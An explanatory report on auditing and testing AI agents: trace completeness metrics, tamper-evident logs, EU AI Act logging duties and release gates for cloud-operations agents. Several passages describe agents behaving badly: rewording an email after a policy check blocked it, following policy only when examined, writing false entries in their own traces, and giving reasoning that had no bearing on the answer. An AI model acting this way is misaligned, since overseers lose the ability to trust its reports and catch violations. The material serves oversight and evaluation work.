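A tester can use a stored run to check whether an agent's answer depended on the documents it retrieved. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from the results at one step of a search agent's run, keeps everything before that step the same, and lets the agent continue from there. *CUE-R* (2026) also replaces documents with irrelevant ones or duplicates them, and measures whether the answer, its grounding and the model's confidence change. The tester should also replay the unaltered run several times to see how often the answer changes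 without any change to the documents.

Replay is harder for agents that use many tools, because a changed result may lead the agent to make calls that weren't in the original run. The tester then needs a copy of the systems as they were during that run. Cloud-OpsBench saves a snapshot of each faulty system and answers the agent's queries from it, so every agent investigates the same incident and nobody has to recreate the fault. If an agent can also change data, for example by issuing refunds, those changes have to go to the copy too.

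Changing the evidence takes much less work in a company's own scenarios, where the customers and records are already invented. The paired scenarios described earlier, in which one version of a request is allowed and the other isn't, are a simple form of reversal. A tester can add a withdrawal by deleting the booking date and checking whether the agent says it can't confirm eligibility. These edits take minutes, and the policy determines the correct response.

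A company that wants some check on every live conversation can have an LLM judge decide whether each step of the agent's written reasoning follows from what the agent retrieved. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 agreed well with human experts on these kinds of labels (kappa 0.754). This method needs no reference answer or accepted path. But the judge sees only what the agent wrote, and an agent can describe a valid analysis that had no influence on its answer. Opus 5.5's run on the PECAM1 question looked like careful analysis on the original data, and only its run on the edited files showed that it would have given the same answer without the evidence.

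## Auditable Agents: how much of a run the record preserves

Replaying a stored run, or checking which tables an agent opened, requires a trace that records what happened. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues break the quality of such a record into parts and give formulas for measuring them. In their opening example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient tells the company that the email revealed confidential information. The company has to work out what the agent did, whether it broke a rule, and who was responsible.

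In a fuller version of the example, the agent first tried to send a different email. A policy check blocked it, the agent changed the text, and a human approved the second version. If the trace contains only the lookups and the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent an ordinary message or found a way around the check.

### The parts of a record

To illustrate the formulas, suppose the run had 20 actions relevant to the company's policies: 15 lookups, a saved draft, the blocked attempt, a saved revision, the approval and the final email. The trace contains 18 of them, with the blocked attempt and the approval missing. Reconstructing an action requires ten fields, such as the time, the tool, its inputs and its result. Each recorded entry has eight of these, omitting the tool's version and whether anyone approved the action.

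action coverage = (relevant actions with at least one field in the record) / (all relevant actions) = 18/20 = 90%

record fidelity = average over the recorded actions of (needed fields kept) / (needed fields) = 8/10 = 80%

Multiplying the two gives 72%, the share of all 200 needed fields that the trace contains. A team should still report them separately, because fidelity is measured only on recorded actions. If a trace has one entry with all ten fields and another with only two, its fidelity is 60%. Deleting the second entry raises fidelity to 100% but lowers action coverage from 100% to 50%.

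Nian and colleagues also count phases, which are unbroken stretches of one kind of activity. The six phases in this run were lookup, drafting, the blocked attempt, revision, approval and sending.

phase coverage = (phases that the record shows) / (phases that occurred) = 4/6 = 67%

gap burden = total length of the phases that the record does not show = 2 actions

The two lost actions are a tenth of the run but a third of its phases. The gap burden is useful because phase coverage is the same whether a missing phase is one step long or a thousand.

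Next come the policies, which have to be rules that a program can check. Suppose that the company has five:

- The email may go only to an address in the customer's record.
- The agent may not open any other customer's record.
- The email may not have attachments.
- A human must approve any email that contains account details.
- The approver may not be the employee who requested the email.

policy decidability rate = (policies that the record is sufficient to decide) / (all policies) = 3/5 = 60%

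The last two rules are undecidable here because the trace doesn't show any approval. For violations that do appear in the record, the paper also defines detection latency as the time from the violation to when it first appears there. If the company's software uploads traces once an hour, the latency can be an hour, even if nobody reads the traces until the next day.

The responsibility chain runs from whatever carried out an action back to whoever started it. In this run, it goes from the tool to the agent to the employee. The database requires a login name, so the records of the 15 lookups include all three, but those of the other three recorded actions include only the tool and the agent.

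attribution completeness = (relevant actions with a fully recovered chain) / (all relevant actions) = 15/20 = 75%

attribution depth = average number of links recovered per relevant action = (15 × 3 + 3 × 2) / 20 = 2.55

The final part is protection against alteration, which the paper grades on a four-level scale instead of as a percentage.

A run counts as auditable only if it meets a separate threshold for each of seven measures: the five percentages, the gap burden and the level of protection. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds. Requiring each one separately is sensible, though, because a average can obscure missing evidence. In this example, the company can't tell whether anyone approved the email, even though the five percentages average 74%.

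Some high scores mean very little. Each company decides which actions are relevant, so a company that counts only the final email gets an action coverage of 100%. A company with no machine-checkable policies also gets a decidability rate of 100% by convention, because none of its policies is undecidable.

### When one field is missing

If a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, recording other events can't make the policy decidable. Nian and colleagues state this as a formal proposition and call it "not a deep result." It matters in practice because a field that the software was never set up to store is missing from every run, whereas a lost event usually damages the record of one. If an agent sends 10,000 emails a month and the trace has no approval field, the approval rule can't be checked for any of them, even with perfect action coverage.

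Adding the field fixes only the records of later runs. For earlier runs, an auditor may find the approval elsewhere, such as in the employee's inbox, but cannot recover a fact that left no trace. It is therefore worth listing the fields each rule needs and comparing them with what the software stores before the agent goes into use. This comparison requires no test runs.

The proof treats every field on a rule's list as necessary in every case, but a practical checker can sometimes decide a case with a field missing. For example, if the stored text of an email contains no account details, the approval rule doesn't apply, so the checker doesn't need the missing field.

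Lost events cause a different kind of error. If the trace lost a lookup of another customer's record, which the second rule forbids, the program would return "comply," as it would for the airline run with the missing cancellation. The decidability rate would count this as a success because it measures whether the record yields a verdict, right or wrong. The error is usually safer when a rule requires something. If a trace that normally includes approvals has lost one, the program reports a violation, which someone can investigate.

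The recipient's complaint is harder to check than any of the five rules, because deciding whether an email disclosed something improper requires interpreting its text. The paper's formulas cover only rules that a program can apply mechanically. A person or an LLM judge could decide if the trace kept the text.

Reporting undecidable cases separately also changes how we interpret a compliance rate. Suppose an auditor checks the approval rule on 200 emails it applies to. The record shows that 114 complied and 6 did not, but it does not contain enough information to decide the other 80.

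| Treatment of the 80 undecidable emails | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as compliant | 194/200 = 97% |
| Leave them out | 114/120 = 95% |
| Count them as violations | 114/200 = 57% |

The true rate could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Leaving out the undecidable cases is reasonable only if they resemble the others, and they may not. Nian and colleagues note that existing tools often record errors, retries and approvals poorly or not at all, and a run with several of these events is probably more likely to contain a violation. It is clearest to report all three counts.

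### The events nobody recorded

The example specifies that the invented run has 20 actions, but an auditor who opened its trace would see only 18, in four phases. With no sign that anything was missing, the auditor might conclude that the record was complete. Most of the formulas divide by a count of what happened, which includes events that nobody recorded. The decidability rate is an exception because it divides by the number of policies, which the company knows.

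Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found no agreed definition of trace completeness and no established way to construct the reference information for it. The formulas in *Auditable Agents* are one proposed definition, but the paper doesn't apply them to a deployed agent. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring completeness in a test environment where a second recorder, the reference harness, captures everything:

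1. Put the agent in a test environment where every model call, tool call, approval and change to data passes through the harness.
2. Leave the company's normal logging on, so that both recorders cover the same run. Two separate runs might differ because the agent took different steps.
3. Match the entries in the two records, then count the events and fields that appear only in the harness's version.

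The tasks should include timeouts, rejected calls, retries and handoffs to a human, because a test that runs smoothly would miss the events most often lost. The sample also has to be large. Even if all 300 events in a sample appear in the company's trace, the true loss rate could be about 1%, or higher if events tend to disappear in groups.

A harness measures logging under test conditions. In live use, the software may drop entries when traffic is heavy, or crash after sending an email but before logging it. The harness can also miss the same tool calls as the ordinary logs if both rely on the same code to report them.

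Another way to get a denominator is to list in advance what the record of each scenario must contain, much as EVIDENT lists the facts that an agent must see. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots. In its hypothetical example, two kitchen robots have to fetch a mug, and the rules forbid opening a cabinet without a supervisor's approval. Both robots open it and complete the task, but only one asks first. That robot's record gets an audit completeness score of 1.0, while the other robot's record gets 0.6 because it contains no decision on whether the action was allowed.

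The second robot's entry is missing, though, because the robot never asked for approval. A list of required entries doesn't show whether the robot skipped a step or the software failed to log it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their measure of phases and suggest recording when each phase begins and ends. An entry such as "no approval requested" would also help.

### Cheaper checks

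Most companies already have other records of what their agents did. The mail server logs each message it sends, the database can log each query, and the approval software may keep its own history. Comparing these records with the traces works on live traffic, without a test environment. Matching by time alone can confuse two similar tool calls, so it helps to give each call a reference number that the receiving service also stores.

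In the email run, this comparison would confirm the 15 lookups and the final email. The mail server's log would not show the blocked attempt, because the policy check stopped the message before it reached the server. That attempt would appear only in the policy check's own log, and the approval only in the log of whatever software the human used. Outside records are therefore better for finding lost reads and writes than lost decisions.

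Software placed between the agent and its tools can provide a second record of every call. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this boundary interception and distinguishes it from logging built into the agent. Boundary interception captures only what crosses the boundary, but it doesn't depend on the agent's own code.

Comparing two incomplete records can also help estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose that on one day the traces contain 180 tool calls, the log at the boundary contains 190, and 171 calls appear in both. The traces then include 171 of the boundary log's 190 calls, or 90%. If they include the same share of all calls, the true total was 180/0.9 = 200. The two records together contain 199 different calls, so about one is probably missing from both. This calculation, which biologists also use to estimate animal populations,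 assumes that the two records lose events independently. If one outage affects both, the estimate of completeness will be too high.

Some checks need only the trace. A gap in numbered entries shows that an entry was lost, and a tool call without a result shows that the result wasn't recorded or the call was interrupted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends counting contradictions in the order of events, such as an agent using information after the record marks it as invalid. A trace can pass all of these checks and still be incomplete, but a failure is a definite fault that an engineer can investigate.

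Completeness in this sense covers events, not the connections between them. A trace may show that the agent read a customer's record and later sent an email, without showing whether the information in the email came from that record. Wang and colleagues suggest testing such links by changing one input and replaying the run, much like the altered-evidence experiments described earlier. They also point out that more than one account of these links may be defensible for the same run, so there may be no single correct answer to score against.

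### Recording a call before it runs

Nian and colleagues present three kinds of evidence that better records are needed and feasible. They built Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it, or holds it for human review. Aegis then records the decision along with the call's inputs, output and time. In the email example, Aegis would have preserved both lost actions, because blocked and approved calls get their own entries, but it would still have recorded only part of the responsibility chain.

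In 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Twenty intercepted calls would add about 0.2 seconds, a small part of a run in which each model reply typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. The delay figures exclude the time a human takes to review a call.

Interruptions may be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but it also flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If false alarms are independent, about a fifth of runs with 20 harmless calls would have at least one. A company could avoid these interruptions by using Aegis only to record calls, but then it wouldn't stop attacks.

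A company still needs records even if software blocks every forbidden call. Someone has to explain a wrongly blocked email to the employee who needed it, and if the check allows a harmful email, the company faces the same questions as before. The company also needs to be able to identify any person who overrode the check.

### Recovering a run without its logs

The paper's missing-log experiments tested how much an auditor can recover from the final text alone. For example, several agents may contribute to a report that someone then copies into an email without the record of who wrote what. Implicit execution tracing uses a secret key to slightly change each agent's word probabilities as it writes. An auditor with the keys can look for the resulting patterns and estimate which agent wrote each passage.

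In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%, and it recovered most of the order in which the agents' contributions appeared. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, attribution accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. This is still far too unreliable for deciding which agent was to blame.

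The company also has to install the method before the agents write the text, so it can't help with older records. In the email example, the method might show which of several agents wrote the sentence that disclosed the information, but not which records the agent had read or whether a human approved the message. Nian and colleagues acknowledge these limits and treat recovery as a supplement to logging.

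The third kind of evidence comes from a security scan of six open-source agent projects. It produced 617 findings, 64% of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Auditable Agents argues that a project that neglects basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. The count also warrants caution because, in a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, the same researchers' tool produced 680 findings and then dismissed 615 as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices.

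Auditable Agents takes all three kinds of evidence from the researchers' own tools and doesn't include a complete audit of any single system. Its experiments show that an agent can keep a detailed record with little delay, but they don't measure how complete the records of today's production agents are.

### Protecting the record from changes

An engineer who uses a trace to fix an agent has no reason to falsify it. When a customer disputes what happened, the company that holds the trace may have one. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, the descriptions of the systems it reviewed do not establish that an outsider could detect a changed trace. Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection:

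| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with write access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | The software only adds entries and prevents deletion and reordering | Nothing ties an entry cryptographically to its contents |
| 2 | A chain of digital fingerprints links the entries | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
| 3 | Digital signatures protect the entries | Someone who holds the signing key can sign a false record |

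At level 2, the software computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, from each entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes the seventh entry, its hash visibly stops matching the one used in the eighth. A signature proves that the holder of a particular key produced the record. If that holder is the company under investigation, it could still replace the whole log. Cutting off the last few entries would also leave a valid, shorter chain. Regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party helps make both changes detectable.

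Auditable Agents also uses verification time as a measure. A company that signs its traces but needs a week to check them will probably check very few.

None of these methods can restore an event that the software never recorded or correct a false entry. Signing a log can't show that nobody changed it before it was signed. An email agent could also write in its trace that it had checked the recipient's address when it hadn't, and a signature would preserve the false statement. Where possible, the entry should therefore come from the tool that did the work and not from the agent's description of it.

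### What OpenTelemetry leaves optional

OpenTelemetry's draft conventions for AI agents standardize the names of the fields in a trace, so one monitoring tool can read records from agents built with different software. The conventions require only a few basic fields, and recording messages is opt-in. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* describes systems that use OpenTelemetry to link each entry to the one that triggered it, which helps an auditor follow a request from the workflow to the agent to the tool.

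The email agent could therefore store all the required fields, log every call, and still score poorly on record fidelity, because the required fields don't include the text of the email or the name of anyone who approved it. A company whose rules depend on such details has to turn on the optional fields or add its own.

Two tools can also use the same field name to mean different things. One might mark an email as sent when the mail server accepts it, and the other when its function finishes without an error. An auditor comparing their records would need each tool's definition.

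### The cost of keeping more

Fuller records create privacy problems. A trace that contains the whole email stores the disclosed information a second time, often in a system that more employees can open. Traces can also contain passwords, confidential documents and details about people who never dealt with the agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends measures such as collecting less data, restricting access, encrypting traces and deleting them on a schedule.

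A company can check some rules without storing the full text. For example, to check that a human approved every email with account details, it can store a yes-or-no label for whether each email contains them, along with who approved it and when. A fingerprint of the email would also let an auditor confirm that a copy supplied by the customer matches the one the agent sent. But nobody can discover a wrong label without the text. Redacting private details can also remove what an auditor needs, so the company should consult its rules when deciding what to redact. As a compromise, it can keep the full text for a short time, with tightly restricted access, and the labels for longer.

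Storage costs depend mainly on whether the agent uses images. Suppose a company has 50,000 runs a day, each with 200 kilobytes of text. That comes to 10 gigabytes a day, or about 1.8 terabytes over six months, which is inexpensive to keep. If each run also produces 50 screenshots of 500 kilobytes, the six-month total is about 230 terabytes.

Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A random tenth of runs is often enough to estimate how frequently an agent breaks a rule, but the run behind a particular complaint has a 90% chance of being missing. For investigating complaints, it works better to keep every run that changed data, sent a message or ended in an error, plus a random share of the rest. The software then has to hold each trace until the run ends, because no one can tell at the start which runs will meet these criteria. Anyone who calculates a compliance rate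 from these traces must also weight the groups by their share of real traffic, as with scenario pass rates.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation.

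For most systems, Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, but doesn't list particular fields to log. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the logs must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 19, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets the same minimum for providers, for logs they control. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change that period.

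These duties don't apply yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2, 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

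An airline's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk, while an agent that screens job applicants probably would. Even for the screening agent, Article 12 sets no minimum percentage of events to log and doesn't mention signatures or fingerprints. A company could keep its logs for the full six months and still lack a field it needs to answer a complaint.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to meet Article 12 where humans and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or a human who didn't really exercise oversight. This is a legal interpretation, not a ruling, but the email example supports the practical point. A log of every tool call would show that the agent sent the message, but the company would still need a record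 of who approved it and what that person saw.

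## Cloud-operations agents: using the indicators to release and monitor

A company can use its traces to settle complaints, and also to decide whether a new version of an agent is fit to release and whether the current one still works. These decisions matter a great deal in cloud operations, where agents manage the servers, storage and networks that a company rents, and one wrong tool call can take a service offline.

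Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues tested agents of this kind in *Beyond Task Completion*, a 2025 study that shares its main title with Cao's paper on corrupt successes. They worked with MontyCloud, a cloud-management company whose existing tests had missed policy violations in tasks that agents completed. They wrote three scenarios based on problems MontyCloud had met in production, using invented data, and ran each one three times with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

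- In the cost scenario, the agent has to cut spending by 30% by shutting down underused servers. The policies tell it to start with non-production servers, verify which environment each server belongs to, and get approval for the change.
- In the security scenario, it has to close off a storage area that has exposed sensitive data to the public for five days, without locking out the services that need it.
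- In the diagnosis scenario, several agents have to find out why a payment service has slowed down. The cause is a faulty network change made five minutes earlier.

| Measure | Cost | Security | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Tools called in the right order | 100% | 33% | 53% |
| Policy looked up before acting | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Dependencies looked up before acting | 100% | 0% | 67% |
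| Required stored information retrieved | 38% | 13% | 51% |
| Safety score from an LLM judge | 85% | 85% | 100% |

In the cost scenario, the agent always ran its diagnostic checks before acting, so it scored 100% for tool order, but it probably looked up the policy in only one of the three runs. In the security scenario, it completed the task and looked up the policy every time, but never checked what else depended on the storage area. A team that tracked only one of these measures would have missed a fault in at least one scenario.

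The 0% for completing the cost task is partly due to the scoring. The agent stopped to ask for permission to shut the servers down, and the test counted that as a failure, even though the policy requires approval. But the skipped lookup is still a problem, because a manager who grants permission will probably assume the agent has checked the policy.

More worryingly, the judge gave the diagnosis scenario 100% on every criterion, although no run had looked up the policy and a program found that runs broke the rules protecting production servers twice on average. A second judge, itself an agent, tested each worker agent and passed the cost agent on all six of its tests. This judge cost 16 times as much as the first. Such tests can't replace reading the trace, because an agent may follow a policy when an examiner asks it to and skip it during ordinary work.

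Three runs per scenario are too few to estimate a pass rate precisely, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

### Before release and on live traffic

Before release, a team controls the starting state and knows the gold outcome, so it can compute all four indicators. On live traffic, it can use only what a program can check in every run and what people have time to review.

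| Indicator | Before release | On every live run | On a sample of live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario pass rate | Compare the result with the gold outcome | No equivalent, but errors, timeouts and handoffs give early warning | People judge whether the agent handled the request correctly |
| Trace completeness | Compare the trace with a second recorder | Look for missing entries and fields, and compare with outside logs | Engineers investigate mismatches |
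| Evidence coverage | Check the list written for each scenario | Check fixed lists for common actions, such as shutting down a server | People decide what an unusual request required |
| Policy compliance | Check every rule | Check the rules that a program can apply | Judges and people apply the rules that need interpretation |

Cloud platforms make it fairly easy to compare an agent's trace with an outside record. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, keeps its own activity log, so a shutdown missing from the agent's trace should still appear there.

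*Evaluating AI Agents in Production* distinguishes monitoring, which scores a run afterward, from guardrails, which can stop an action before it takes effect. A rule against shutting down production servers belongs in a guardrail, because monitoring would detect the shutdown only after it happened. A slow LLM judge is better suited to monitoring, where it doesn't keep anyone waiting.

Some traces are too long for a judge model to read. When Madvil and colleagues gave whole coding traces to three recent models, 23% to 29% of the traces did not fit into the model's input. If the monitoring software silently drops such traces, the compliance rate covers only the shorter runs, so the team should report the overlong traces as undecided.

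Reviewers usually concentrate on suspicious runs, which is efficient but distorts the totals. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests in a day and the automatic checks flag 200. Reviewers read all 200 and find 60 violations. They also read 300 runs chosen at random from the other 9,800 and find three. The estimated total is

60 + 9,800 × (3/300) = 158 violations, or 1.6% of requests

Of the 500 reviewed runs, 12.6% had violations, which is far too high as an estimate for all traffic. Counting only the violations among flagged runs gives 0.6%, which is too low. Only the random sample suggests that most violations escaped the checks, but it contains just three violations, so the number that escaped could be from about 20 to 280.

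*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system of this kind at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. The system sends three groups of customer-service conversations for close review: the most suspicious, those near the threshold for suspicion, and a sample of low-scoring or rare ones that might reveal new kinds of failure. A low customer rating can make a conversation suspicious but doesn't count as proof of an error. The reviewing model isn't given the version of the agent that produced the conversation, so it can't simply learn to attribute errors to one version.

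Smaller teams do something similar. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, every team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. On two of these teams, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring answers along with a random sample of the rest.

Fewer teams test systematically before release. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons of two versions. Two teams had spent months collecting and labeling data for tests. A LangChain survey cited in *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* found a similar gap, as 89% of respondents had some way to observe their agents, but only 52% ran tests on fixed cases and 37% scored live traffic.

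### Turning a live failure into a scenario

In *How to build a trust platform for your agent* (2026), Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, describes how it connected monitoring to testing for its Assistant. The Assistant grew from an internal hackathon project into a public product in a little over six months. At first, engineers tested a few basic uses and heard about problems when someone sent a screenshot of a strange conversation. They then recorded conversations, added automatic checks and LLM judges, and set up alerts for falling scores.

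In the process Grafana Labs recommends, software collects low-scoring conversations, a person or an agent annotates them, and the useful ones are added to the test suite. When someone proposes a change to the agent, the suite can run on both versions and block the change if the results get worse. After release, engineers monitor the new version and can revert to the old one. Grafana Labs sells the tools for this process and gives no figures on how many failures it prevented, so its account is better evidence of how such a process works than of how effective it is.

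Suppose a cloud agent shuts down a server labeled "test" that a payment service depended on. Turning this failure into a useful scenario takes several steps:

1. Find the cause. Jiang and colleagues separate faults in the model from faults in the policy, the tools, the judge and the infrastructure. If the policy never told the agent to check dependencies, the company has to fix the policy before it can write a fair gold outcome.
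2. Give the failure a specific name. "Shut down a server without checking dependencies" tells an engineer what to test, while "reasoning problem" doesn't.
3. Group similar failures and add one representative of each group. Twenty nearly identical shutdowns would give one fault the weight of twenty in the pass rate.
4. Rebuild the starting state and confirm that the old version can still fail. If it never does, the scenario has probably lost whatever caused the mistake.
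5. Run the new version from the beginning. Replaying the old trace only shows what the old version did.

The team should also record which versions of the scenarios, judge and prompts it used. Otherwise, a change in the pass rate could come from any of them.

### A weighted total or separate gates

An average can hide a forbidden action, although a single number makes a release decision easier. Suppose a company tests two versions of a cloud agent on 200 runs each.

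| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario pass rate | 90% | 96% |
| Trace completeness | 98% | 99% |
| Evidence coverage | 92% | 96% |
| Policy compliance | 100% | 98.5% |
| Average | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| Production servers shut down without approval | 0 | 3 |

The new version has the better average, but three of its runs shut down a production server without approval. If live requests resembled the test, 10,000 requests a day would lead to 150 such shutdowns. A separate release gate that allows no unapproved shutdowns would block the new version's release.

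*ClawProBench* tries to protect its total from this problem. It scores each run as

run score = *G* × (0.65*C* + 0.35*P*) × (1 − *E*)

where *C* is the correctness of the result, *P* is the quality of the process, *E* is a penalty for unnecessary tool calls, and *G* is a safety gate that lowers the score after a violation. Suppose that a run has *C* = 1, *P* = 0.9 and no unnecessary calls, but includes an unapproved shutdown. Without the gate, it would score 0.965. If the violation sets *G* to 0, the run scores 0, however good the rest of it was.

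But the benchmark then averages the runs. If the new version scores 0.965 on 197 runs and 0 on the other three, its average is 0.951. An old version that scored 0.93 on every run, with no violations, would still rank below it. The gate in the formula only affects the score of each run, so a release decision also needs a count of forbidden actions across all runs. *ClawProBench* warns against treating its scores as approval to deploy an agent.

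*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit on the total trust score, which combines ten measures. Security has a weight of only 8%, so an agent with 0 for security and 100 for everything else would average 92. To prevent this, *AgentAudit* caps the total at 30 if the score for security or either of two other critical measures is 29.9 or lower. The same agent's total would therefore jump from 30 to 94.4 if its security score rose from 29.9 to 30.

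The security score is also an average, covering six types of attack. Poisoned tools have a weight of 15%, so an agent that fails completely against them but resists every other attack scores 85 for security and 98.8 overall. The cap never applies because averaging hides the failure.

A combined score can be reasonable when measures trade off against each other. Jiang and colleagues average the test pass rate with the share of test runs in which reviewers confirmed no error. One experimental version had confirmed errors in only 1.88% of runs because it handed each conversation to a human in the first turn. It passed 15.1% of the test, so its combined score was very low. A minimum pass rate would also have rejected this version, but strict release rules can reject good versions too. A rule that neither measure may get worse would have blocked three of the company's five updates, including the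 last and best. In two of those three, the decline was at most two of the 559 test cases.

It is probably best to give forbidden actions a gate that no other result can offset, and to allow small trade-offs among the remaining measures. Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction in their formal definition of an acceptable replacement, which tolerates a small loss of quality but no increase in serious violations.

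A gate should also specify how often the agent must pass. On 68 of *ClawProBench*'s scenarios, the average agent passed 66% at least once in three attempts but only 29% all three times. A team that reruns a failed release test until it passes is measuring something closer to the at-least-once rate.

The gate also has to apply to changes in the software around the model. *ClawProBench* ran the same models on four releases of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. The number of scenarios that one model passed in all three attempts ranged from 15 to 25 across releases. Chance may explain some of that spread, but it is large enough that a company should rerun its tests after updating this software.

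Frequent tests don't have to include every scenario. According to *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), the developers of an analytics agent tested it 574 times in 52 days, about 11 times a day. They found that a fixed subset of questions with a balanced mix of difficulty closely reproduced the full results, and adopted such subsets for routine use. A subset chosen to predict the average could easily leave out the rare scenarios that test for forbidden actions, so a team should include those every time.

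### What a test without violations proves

Suppose the new version makes no unapproved shutdowns in 300 independent runs. If its true violation rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A higher rate would make a clean test even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1%. For *n* runs without a violation, this bound is approximately 3/*n*.

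| Independent runs without a violation | 95% upper bound | Violations per day at that rate, with 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true violation rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 300 runs without a violation can't rule out 100 violations a day. That many would be disastrous if they were production shutdowns, though acceptable if they were awkward greetings.

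Several common mistakes make the bound look tighter than it is. Only runs in which the agent could have broken the rule should count. If 40 of the 300 involved a production server, the bound is about 7%. Three runs each of 100 scenarios also provide less evidence than 300 unrelated runs, because runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. And if the checker detects only half of all violations, the bound doubles.

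The calculation also depends on the test resembling live traffic. If every server in the test is clearly labeled, a thousand runs without a failure are weak evidence of how the agent will handle mislabeled servers in production.

At the cloud study's average of about six cents per run, 30,000 runs would cost less than $2,000. The hard part is writing 30,000 scenarios that differ in relevant ways. For the most dangerous actions, it is more practical to remove the agent's permission to perform them or have software block them until a human approves.

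### Do test results predict live performance?

Jiang and colleagues tested six versions of Keeta's agent on the same 559 cases. They also put each version into live service while another agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, handled the rest of the traffic. The last column below compares the share of four- and five-star customer ratings.

| Version | Test pass rate | Test runs with a confirmed error | Combined score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
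|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | 93.3 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | 94.4 | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 94.9 | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 95.4 | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | 95.5 | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | 96.1 | +1.7 points |

V3 had the highest pass rate but was 3.1 points behind GPT-5.4 in live satisfaction, where V5 did best despite a lower pass rate. Across the six versions, the correlation with live satisfaction is about 0.5 for the pass rate and 0.7 for the combined score, but with so few versions, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The combined score rose with every update, even from V0 to V1, when the satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 widened.

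Few customers left ratings in the early periods, so part of this movement may be noise. V4's and V5's leads over GPT-5.4 are not statistically significant. Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of whether an agent behaved acceptably, because customers may give a low rating when a courier is late or when the policy forbids the refund they want.

A bank-card support system gave more encouraging results. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a high correlation between scores in simulation and in production across four versions. However, automated evaluators produced both sets of scores, so the correlation may partly reflect the evaluators' biases. In a live comparison, the share of requests resolved without human help was 4.9 percentage points higher for an agent the company developed with the help of simulation than for its card-delivery agent. The comparison doesn't show how the first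 agent would have done without the simulations.

A simulation can correctly predict the direction of a change's effect but misjudge its size. *UserArena* (2026) compared how a change to a shopping system affected click rates in simulation and among real users. The closest simulator underestimated the real effect by 28.7%.

Part of the problem is that simulated users differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people take the customer's role in τ-bench and compared them with 31 language models. The models were easier to serve, which raised the agents' success rates, and they gave uniformly positive feedback where people expressed dissatisfaction. The benchmark's scores were essentially unrelated to the quality people perceived.

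In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent's success rate differed by nearly nine points depending on which of two Claude models simulated the customer. A team that changes its simulator between releases could mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the agent.

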